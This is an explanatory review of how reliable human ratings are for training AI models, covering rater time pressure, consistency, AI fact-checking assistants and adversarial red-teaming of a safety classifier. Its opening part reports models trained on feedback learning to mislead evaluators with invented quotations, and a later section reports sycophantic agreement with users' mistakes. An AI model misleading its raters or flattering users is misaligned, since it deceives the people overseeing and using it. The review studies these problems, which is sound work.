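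The most serious problem concerned the reading task. The reward models received the question, the possible answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The model in training received very little of the passage, because the code cut it to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, a more capable model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. In 86% to 89% of cases they did not. Under these conditions, the model could learn to argue well but not to answer correctly.

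When they repeated the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, some choosing A and others B. Even the starting model supplied with the code chose B for 88.5% of questions.

The programming task had milder faults. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and solutions had to fit within 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues think these faults probably don't explain most of that result.

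They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%.

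In a further test, Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy fell back to about chance, which confirms that the missing text had kept the model from learning. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The older model or the original instructions must therefore have contributed to that pattern, although the researchers attribute it entirely to the missing text in their summary.

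They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so their result shows that a properly informed model learned to answer more accurately, but not that people would have accepted fewer of its remaining mistakes.

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence about how often it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgements in the usual way.

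The original researchers replied that they had weakened the reward models on purpose. They argued that a reward model without the document imitates a rater who has too little time to check a long one. They added that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They also said they had never instructed a model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, though they accepted that people could disagree about where unintended deception begins.

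The reply is only partly convincing. A rater who reads a fifth of a passage can still catch some invented quotations, but a reward model given none of the passage can't detect any. The evaluators did make errors, which show how badly people can judge a model that has learned to argue without having the answer. The reading results are much weaker evidence about a developer whose reward model is given the same documents as its raters. The programming result is stronger because its reward did depend on whether the program worked, but the experiment still needs to be repeated with the full problem descriptions.

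### Changing the amount of time

Most experiments that vary the time available come from outside AI training. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes one that gave some participants enough time for a critical-thinking task and others too little. Those with enough time scored higher on judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of what they read.

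The overall effect had an *F* statistic of 23.29 with 1 and 381 degrees of freedom. The share of the remaining variation that time explains, once the other factors in the analysis have explained theirs, follows from those numbers:

$$\frac{F}{F+381} = \frac{23.29}{404.29} \approx 5.8\%$$

If the two groups were about the same size, this corresponds to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation, so a typical participant with enough time would score higher than about 69% of those without it. The effect accounted for 4.9% of the variation for relevance and a little over 3% each for stance and trustworthiness. People in a hurry may find it easier to notice that something is off topic than that its source is unreliable, although the experiment did not test the difference between these effects.

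How long people have before answering can also change the standard they apply. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which participants judged whether someone had broken a rule. Some had to answer within 4 seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Those who waited relied more on the rule's wording and less on its purpose than those who had to answer quickly.

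Two raters could apply the same guideline sensibly and still disagree. If a park bans vehicles to keep walkers safe, an ambulance that drives in to reach someone who has collapsed breaks the rule as written but arguably not its purpose, so neither allowing it nor forbidding it is simply a mistake. Similarly, if a rating guideline says an answer "must cite a source", a hurried rater might forgive a missing citation for a fact that everyone knows, while a rater with more time marks the answer down. Their disagreement would look like carelessness in an audit.

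Four seconds is far less than a rater gets for a written answer, though it is about as long as raters took to compare each pair of clips in the 2017 robotics and Atari experiments. Neither of the experiments that varied time involved comparing chatbot answers, so their effect sizes can't be assumed to apply to that task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features instead of evaluating answers carefully. Both results are consistent with this warning, but neither measures how much raters do this in AI training.

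A direct test would cost little for a company that collects hundreds of thousands of ratings. Suppose raters choose correctly 75% of the time with a 10-minute limit and 70% with a 3-minute limit. A researcher would need about 1,250 independent ratings under each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The ratings would take about 270 hours and cost roughly $4,000 in wages at $15 an hour. A real experiment would need more ratings, because repeated ratings from the same people are not fully independent.

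### What a quick choice reveals

People usually choose faster when one option seems much better than the other, so response times might show how strongly a rater prefers the answer they chose, which a comparison alone doesn't record.

Psychologists often describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total. Impressions of the two answers push the total up towards A or down towards B, with random jolts along the way. The person chooses A when the total reaches a limit *a*, or B when it reaches −*a*. If *v* is the strength of the person's preference for A, and the jolts have a standard size, then

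$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When *a* is 0.5, the formula for the probability is the same as Bradley and Terry's, with *v* as the difference between the two scores. A preference of 1 point then takes 0.23 units of time on average, and a preference of 10 points takes 0.05. In the earlier example where 60% of people slightly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other, the minority would choose more than four times as fast.

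For one person, the strength of preference is easy to recover. If each choice of A counts as 1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is *v*/*a*. Estimating it for a group of people with different preferences is harder, because a fast answer and a slow one may come from different people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average strength of preference in a group without knowing who gave which answer. According to the paper, the standard datasets for training language models do not record response times, although recording them would take little extra work.

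Time pressure could undermine the method, which assumes that all raters have the same limit *a* and estimates it from the data. In the drift-diffusion model, hurrying means settling for a lower limit. Suppose most raters have a limit of 0.5, but one hurried rater has a limit of 0.25 and prefers A by 1 point. This rater picks A only 62% of the time, instead of 73% at a limit of 0.5, but answers so quickly that a researcher who assumes a limit of 0.5 would estimate the preference at 2 points. If all the raters hurried equally, the method could still work, because the estimated limit would fall for everyone.

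When two answers are long, raters spend most of the measured time reading, so a slow reader with a strong preference would look undecided. Researchers would have to measure reading time separately or start the clock when the rater finishes reading. Raters paid by the task could also learn that fast ratings count for more, which would give them another reason to rush.

### Tone, length and the order of questions

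Raters' errors depend on how an answer is written as well as on how long raters have to read it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked people to score the overall quality of outputs from four models and of the reference answers that came with the data. One group gave only this score, while another also checked each output for a list of specific errors, such as contradictions, factual mistakes and harmful content.

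The overall scores followed the listed errors more closely in the group that had checked for them. This is a priming effect, in which an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. A developer who wants factual mistakes to count for more might achieve that by asking about them first. But two developers could also get different scores for the same answers from similar raters merely because their forms differed.

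People preferred longer outputs until repetition became a problem. They also scored the reference answers lowest overall of the five sources, so a developer who treats such references as the ideal would be training the model towards the kind of answer raters liked least.

Confident wording is harder to deal with, because it can hide the error. Wen and colleagues cite Hosking's experiment as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the writing is assertive, and other research as evidence that they do the same when answers are long or sycophantic. A rater who has no time to look up a solvent's boiling point may think "it boils at 56 °C" shows more knowledge than "I think it boils somewhere around 60 °C". If raters prefer the confident version often enough, a model can learn to stop expressing uncertainty without learning any chemistry.

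*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends asking for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy and fluency when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses. Otherwise, each rater may judge by whichever quality stands out. If a developer needs a single overall rating, it can tell raters which quality to prioritise. The paper also recommends letting raters say they are unsure without penalty. This would help with the solvent example if the rater realises that the confident answer needs checking.

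### Critics and fact-checking assistants

Developers could also give raters an AI assistant that points out faults or gathers evidence, which would save time on checking. But the assistant makes mistakes too, and a rater who trusts it may repeat them.

OpenAI tested the idea in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that McAleese and colleagues built to criticise the output of other models, especially code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. There was also a trade-off, because a critic that catches more faults also reports more that do not exist. A rater who believes an invented fault would mark down a correct program, which the rater might not have done without help.

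Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied which parts of an AI assistant's output help raters and which mislead them. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users and had skilled raters establish whether each was accurate. They then built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it many times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

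The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. A majority vote among the people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

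Next, Jain and colleagues divided a pool of raters among ten conditions, one without help and nine that showed different parts of the fact-checker's output. The results on the 280 uncertain sentences included these:

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
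| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Only the search results with selected quotations raised overall accuracy significantly. Raters who saw them had less checking to do but still had to reach a verdict themselves, and a good quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Raters trusted the AI too much even though they saw a warning in several places that it could be mistaken.

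In a larger trial, raters who saw the search results and quotations raised the combined accuracy of people and fact-checker to 91.3%, with 29% fewer errors than the fact-checker made alone. This result may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold partly because it worked well on these same sentences. Some of the raters had also practised in earlier rounds.

Raters improved with practice. In a later round with the same pool, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, now reduced the overall odds of a correct rating by about 27%. An assistant that helps new raters can therefore make experienced ones less accurate, and a developer who tested it only once would miss this.

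Some of the raters' improvement may also have come from spending nearly twice as long on each sentence. They averaged 13 ratings an hour across the trials in the later round, compared with 25 in the first. The comparison is loose because the trials differed in other ways.

### Does the help work on other tasks?

Fact-checking suits an assistant because a web search can often show whether a claim is true. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, including expert science questions, long documents, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be acting deceptively. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people recruited through Prolific.

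The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly and a majority vote of people 49.9%. Passing the questions the model was least certain about to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain too small for the experiment to detect reliably. People could correct the model on just 8.9% of the questions, and its confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

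Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for questions on which it was least confident. On the 122 questions used for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions that the model got right, where people gained 17.4 percentage points. On questions it got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

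Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because they found no clear sign that the help let people catch the model's mistakes. But the suggestions did not measurably make people worse on those questions, unlike the verdicts in Jain and colleagues' trial. The written explanations show some harm in individual cases. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second even when it was correct, and on tedious tasks some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

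GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller parts, answered the parts it was sure of, and left the rest to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages, lowered it by 41.7 points on expert science questions, and made no difference on deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people couldn't catch that problem by working through the subtasks.

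The participants were not specialists, and a chemist or a programmer might have corrected GPT-5-mini more often. A larger model would probably have made fewer mistakes, but they might have been harder to spot.

People can rely too much on an AI assistant even when they have enough time. In the critical-thinking experiment, participants with enough time and no AI scored 44.3% at judging trustworthiness, while those who also had a language model available throughout scored 34.0%, perhaps because they left the checking of sources to the model. The researchers advise caution because the effect was modest and appeared for only one of the three skills. If the effect holds for raters, a developer that pays for more rating time could lose part of the benefit by also supplying an AI assistant.

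*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from court cases that a claimant can win because the other side never responded. Reviewers have to check whether the claim meets each legal requirement. People working alone were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement, but people working with it outperformed it on most of them. They adopted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and the correct suggestions they accepted outweighed the wrong ones. Reviewing a legal claim differs from rating a chatbot, but both judgements are easier to check when someone has first broken them into specific requirements, as the lawyers and physicians who write rubrics do.

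## What rating datasets show about agreement and consistency

Controlled experiments can show what causes raters' errors, but few researchers have run them on AI training work. Existing rating datasets are much larger, and researchers can use them to measure inter-rater agreement (how often different people gave the same judgement on the same item) and self-consistency (how often one person gave the same judgement on the same item twice).

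Neither check shows why judgements differ. If ratings made late in the day match less often, the raters may have been tired, or the developer may have sent out harder items in the afternoon. To find out, someone would have to assign items to mornings and afternoons at random.

### What 72% agreement means

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project (Stiennon et al.), two raters comparing the same summaries made the same choice 72% of the time. On a smaller set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

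Two people tossing coins would agree on 50% of comparisons. A common correction asks how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.44$$

Correcting for chance matters when comparing projects. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose among four outputs, so chance agreement was 25%. On a sentiment task, a researcher and a rater agreed 44% of the time, which comes to 0.25 after the correction.

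Very different groups of raters could produce OpenAI's 72%:

- Every comparison has a better summary, and each rater independently picks it 83% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72).
- In 44% of comparisons the choice is obvious and everyone makes it. In the other 56%, raters in effect toss a coin.
- Raters never waver, but 83% of them apply one standard and 17% apply the opposite one.

Raters might disagree because they guess at random on hard comparisons, make occasional mistakes, or hold opposite standards. Majority votes help to rule out the first explanation. If raters were guessing, the majority of three would agree with a researcher no more often than a single rater does. Under either of the other explanations, agreement would rise from 72% to about 78%, provided the researchers behave like the raters. Stiennon and colleagues measured a rise from 72% to 77%, so guessing probably explains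 little of the disagreement. Telling occasional mistakes from opposite standards requires asking the same raters to repeat the same comparisons. Raters who make mistakes would repeat their own choices 72% of the time, while raters with fixed standards would always repeat them.

Some comparisons were also much harder than others. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. In one hard case, raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post by a woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered most of her worries but included doubts she had not quite expressed. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four raters chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one.

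When OpenAI's researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of their earlier disagreement may have come from missed details or different readings of the standard, although colleagues also sometimes give way to each other in a discussion.

### One rater, two scores

Most RLHF datasets can't be used to check whether people rate consistently, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies two datasets that allow a check. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies during conversations. In the other, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

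To find similar prompts that the same person had rated, Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a rater's own scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

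Both percentages include ratings that may have been reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved identical replies. In nearly all the rest, the rater had scored two different replies to the same prompt, and one may have been better. The PRISM percentage is also hard to reconcile with the average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. If four fifths of the gaps were under 15 points, the remaining gaps would have to average at least 59, but the ones the researchers examined closely averaged 35. In a wider count of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent.

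The PluriHarms figure is based on seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of them equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a rater could be right to score them far apart. On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. These are better estimates of how often wording alone changed a rater's score.

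Two of the equivalent pairs show why it matters whether raters' scores shift in the same direction. One pair asked, in slightly different words, how to find weaknesses in an app. More than a fifth of raters gave the two versions scores over 30 points apart, but the increases and decreases cancelled out, leaving almost equal averages of 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the two versions 100 and 0, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Hiring more raters could remove most of the first effect, but not the second. Some raters may also have seen a real difference between the two reactor prompts that the researchers did not.

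### Four explanations for a changed score

In the strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases from PRISM into four types. In each case, one person had given different scores to an identical reply from the same model to the same prompt. The largest type was the non-attitude, an idea that goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same survey question almost at random when asked again months later.

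| Type of rating | Cases | One rater's scores for the same reply | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion but has to give a score | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for answering "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot, and different considerations come to mind each time | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask the question more carefully |
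| Measurement artifact: the rater misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention | 4 | 47 and 1 for merely repeating the user's words | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view that has not settled | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | Train on the rating and preserve differences between people |

The counts are weak evidence of how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at people who had changed their scores and inferred each rater's state of mind from the content. They labelled a changed score a non-attitude largely because they could think of no reason to have an opinion about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were therefore classed as non-attitudes mostly because of the method. A slip of the mouse would produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that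 raters who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They first sorted the prompts into topics, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and topic:

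$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the topic}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within the topic as across all topics. When the researchers split the raters at the median, the more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the less consistent half would make the verdicts stricter.

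They then simulated a small project by drawing five raters for each prompt and recording whether most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 prompts out of 150, so 11.3% is the better figure for the effect of removing less consistent raters. Verdicts on an ordinary set of prompts would probably change less often, because Li and colleagues deliberately drew 64% of theirs from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a few points can change the verdict.

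A more serious objection is that the ratio may treat careful judgment as inconsistency. A rater who gives 5 to a question about how reactors are cooled and 95 to a request to sabotage one has scores that vary widely within a single topic. Another rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions a reactor looks very consistent, and also strict. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from how the researchers measured consistency, and the filter could remove people who read the prompts carefully.

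Nobody has tested whether the filter would improve a trained model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because in 2020 OpenAI excluded raters who often disagreed with its researchers and this did not help its reward model.

### Asking again three days later

The simplest test of self-consistency is to show someone the same two answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper about chatbots that remember their users, includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

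Participants preferred the same answer again 68.0% of the time. They did so in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) when they had first called the answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, which they did 18% of the time in the main study. Someone who said this at the same rate and otherwise picked an answer at random would match an earlier preference 41% of the time.

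With only 75 comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and more once the calculation allows for the same ten people making all of them. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Still, self-consistency of this order would be important, because it limits how often raters can agree with each other. If one rater chooses answer A with probability *p*, another chooses it with probability *q*, and every choice is independent, then

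$$\text{agreement between them} = \text{their average self-consistency} - (p-q)^2$$

Two people therefore can't agree with each other more often, on average, than they agree with themselves. The formula also divides disagreement into inconsistency within each rater and lasting differences between raters. OpenAI's 72% agreement rate was 28 points short of perfect. If its raters would have repeated their own choices 80% of the time, inconsistency accounts for 20 of those points and lasting differences for 8. If they would have repeated 95% of their choices, the split is 5 and 23.

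Raters' inconsistency also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of participants' strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. Leaving ties aside, someone who makes the same choice 73.9% of the time when asked again picks their usual favourite about 85% of the time. Even a perfect model of that person would fail to predict about 15% of their choices.

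The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, because slight ones had proved less stable. But OpenAI found that its reward model did better when the training data included low-confidence ratings. Both choices can be right, because doubtful ratings make a test harder to interpret, but a model can still learn from thousands of them which answer people lean towards.

### More items or more raters

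A developer with a budget for 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 items or 20 ratings for each of 50. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for tests that compare two AI models. They built a simulator from existing collections of ratings, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. The simulator generated results for two models that really differed, and the researchers checked whether a statistical test could detect the difference. They tried 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item.

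For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total. Korn and Welty (2026) report in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research blog post about the work, that the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than 10 raters per item, whereas AI researchers usually use one to five.

The best split depends on what the test measures. If the aim is to see how often a model matches the majority's verdict, more items usually help more. If the aim is to see whether it captures the range of opinion, more raters per item help more. A rough calculation shows why:

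| Use of 1,000 ratings | Typical error in a model's measured accuracy, if the true figure is 80% and the verdicts are right | Typical error in the share of people who call a comment toxic, if the true share is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 rater each | 1.3 points | 49 points |
| 200 items, 5 raters each | 2.8 points | 22 points |
| 50 items, 20 raters each | 5.7 points | 11 points |

With five raters per comment, a developer could hardly tell a comment that 60% of people find toxic from one that 80% do.

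The 1,000-rating result holds for at least one measure per dataset, but that may not be the measure a developer cares about. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for many common measures.

These results are about testing models and do not carry over directly to training them. A reward model can combine what it learns from thousands of similar comparisons, so OpenAI's decision in 2020 to collect only one rating per comparison, in order to cover more comparisons, may still have been sensible. In both testing and training, adding raters does not remove a bias they all share.

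### Whose judgements developers collect

Hiring more raters captures the range of opinion only among the kinds of people who get hired. When OpenAI surveyed its summary raters in 2020, 21 replied. Of those, about 62% were women, 85% had at least an undergraduate degree, and none was 60 or older. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that on tasks where people might disagree about how a model should behave, the raters should include members of the groups it will affect.

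PluriHarms gives some idea of how much a rater's background affects harm scores. Li and colleagues asked their 100 participants, recruited through Prolific, about their age, education, politics, religion and experience of online abuse, and gave them questionnaires on values and empathy. People who had seen more online toxicity or used social media more often tended to give higher harm scores, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Participants' race, income, sexual orientation and how important religion was to them did not predict scores on their own, though some did in combination with particular topics, such as harm to children.

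These effects were small. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved self-harm or crime, accounted for 27.3% of the variation in scores. Raters' traits accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues note that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation lay between prompts. A developer can recruit a balanced group of raters to correct an average that leans towards one section of the public, but a person's age and politics would not be a good guide to how they will score a given prompt.

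Knowing a person's earlier scores helps more in predicting their ratings. When Li and colleagues adapted AI safety models to individual raters, the models predicted those raters' scores significantly better. This supports their view that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Ghafouri and colleagues, studying the same dataset, emphasised how often people contradicted themselves. The findings are compatible, since a rater can be stricter than average on most prompts and still change their score by 30 points when the wording changes.

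Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether raters' backgrounds predicted inconsistency and found almost no relationship. A developer therefore can't get more consistent ratings by excluding a particular group of raters.

A hundred people from one recruitment website can't represent the users of a chatbot that operates worldwide. D3code, one of the datasets in Google's simulations, is broader, with judgements from 4,309 people in 21 countries, balanced by age and gender. But those people judged whether a text was offensive, which is only a small part of what raters judge when they compare a chatbot's answers.

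### Length and agreement with the user

Datasets can also show which features of an answer go along with high ratings. In 2020, OpenAI chose posts with summaries of similar length, but its trained models still learned to write longer ones. Adjusting for length lowered the share of raters who preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones by about 5 percentage points. Length also explained about a third of the largest model's advantage over a model of the same size that had only imitated examples.

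The adjustment for length can't show whether raters liked length for its own sake. A longer summary can include more of the post, and the trained models had improved most on coverage. If length mattered only because it made room for useful facts, adjusting for it would hide a real improvement. An experiment could settle the question by giving raters summaries that state the same facts at different lengths.

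Agreement with the user is a more worrying pattern, because an answer can agree with someone and be false. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined the company's own comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found that both raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a truthful one. Shapira and colleagues found a similar tendency when they tested public reward models. Ratings may not be the only cause, though. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that sycophancy on questions of opinion also increased with model size.

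People don't always prefer personalised answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared an answer that used the chatbot's memories of them with one that did not. When the researchers told the models to use these memories whenever possible, participants preferred the personalised answer in 34.6% of comparisons and the other in 49.3%. When the models were told to use memories only when they would clearly help, the figures were 43.3% and 40.6%. AI judges chose the personalised answers considerably more often than participants did, so a developer who replaced people with those judges could train a chatbot to mention a user's job or family more often than the user wants.

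### Telling careless ratings from differences in values

In a single batch of comparisons, a careless rater and a rater with unusual values can look exactly alike, since both often disagree with everyone else. Repeated items help to tell them apart:

| Do raters repeat their own choices? | Do they agree with each other? | Likely explanation | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often not | Often not | Haste, inattention, a confusing question or no real opinion | Allow more time, clarify the question, let raters say they are unsure, collect more ratings |
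| Usually | Often not | Different values, or different readings of the instructions | Ask for reasons and clarify the instructions, then preserve any disagreement that remains |
| Usually | Usually | A sound judgement or a shared bias | Check against evidence that does not depend on the raters |

More ratings from the same population would help in the first row but would not settle the disagreement in the second. If 60% of raters want a chatbot to answer questions about recreational drugs frankly and 40% want it to discourage the user, the developer has to choose a policy, let users choose, or train a reward model that predicts the range of opinion.

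Repeated items can't show whether raters disagree because they hold different values or because they read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. All three could be consistent while judging different qualities. If they would agree on what a good answer is once the instructions named the quality to judge, personalising a chatbot to each of them would be the wrong remedy. A developer could find out by interviewing some raters, rewriting the instructions and checking whether the disagreement shrinks.

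Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart so that people are less likely to remember their first answer. In their example, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to judge an individual rater. That seems optimistic, because someone whose true rate of repeating their choices is 75% could easily match on as few as 11 or as many as 19 out of 20. That many repeats might expose a person who is guessing, but a ranking of competent raters based on them would mostly reflect luck.

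## Experiments in which people write adversarial examples

Asking raters the same question twice can expose careless ratings, but not failures that no rater has seen. Developers pay people to look for rare failures because finding them by testing a model on ordinary inputs takes too long.

### Why random testing is not enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of ordinary inputs, and a developer tests it on *n* inputs drawn at random. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

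$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 1,000 inputs without a failure, the developer can be fairly confident only that the model fails on less than 0.3% of inputs. A product that answers ten million prompts a day could still fail on up to 30,000 of them.

To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 inputs, a developer would need 300,000 tests without a failure. If a rater takes three minutes to judge each answer, that is 15,000 hours of work, and the result assumes that no rater overlooked a failure. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of inputs as in the tests, which isn't true of people who want to misuse the model.

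### The loop

Most experiments with human attackers follow the same steps:

1. A person writes an input that they expect the model to handle badly.
2. The model answers, usually at once, so the writer can see what happened and try again.
3. The writer or a second person confirms that the answer is a failure.
4. The developer adds the example to the training data, with a label or a comparison that marks the failure, and retrains the model.
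5. People attack the retrained model and look for new ways to make it fail.

The share of attacks that succeed shows how hard the model was to break for the people who tried, given the time and help they had. It is not an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the attacks are not a random sample of ordinary use.

### Offensive messages that look harmless

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook used this loop to improve a classifier that sorted messages into offensive and safe. They first trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Online workers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. The researchers used a fairly open definition of offensive, which covered any message that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new acquaintance online.

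Each worker could score up to five points in a round, with two tries for each point. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each one. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

Workers also used less profanity and relied more on negation, figurative language and knowledge of the world when they had to get past the classifier. When the researchers simply asked for offensive messages, 18.2% contained profanity. Among messages that got past the classifier, the share was 2.6% in the first round and 1.2% in the third.

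The classifier was still weak against a kind of attack it had not trained on. When workers could reply within a conversation, their average score rose again to 2.89, because a sentence that is harmless on its own can be cruel as a reply.

Training on attacks also made the classifier more suspicious of ordinary comments. The precision and recall figures that Dinan and colleagues report for Wikipedia comments work out as follows:

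| Training data | Offensive comments missed, per 100 offensive comments | Safe comments wrongly flagged, per 100 offensive comments |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 18 | 14 |
| The same, plus three rounds of ordinary offensive messages | 18 | 18 |
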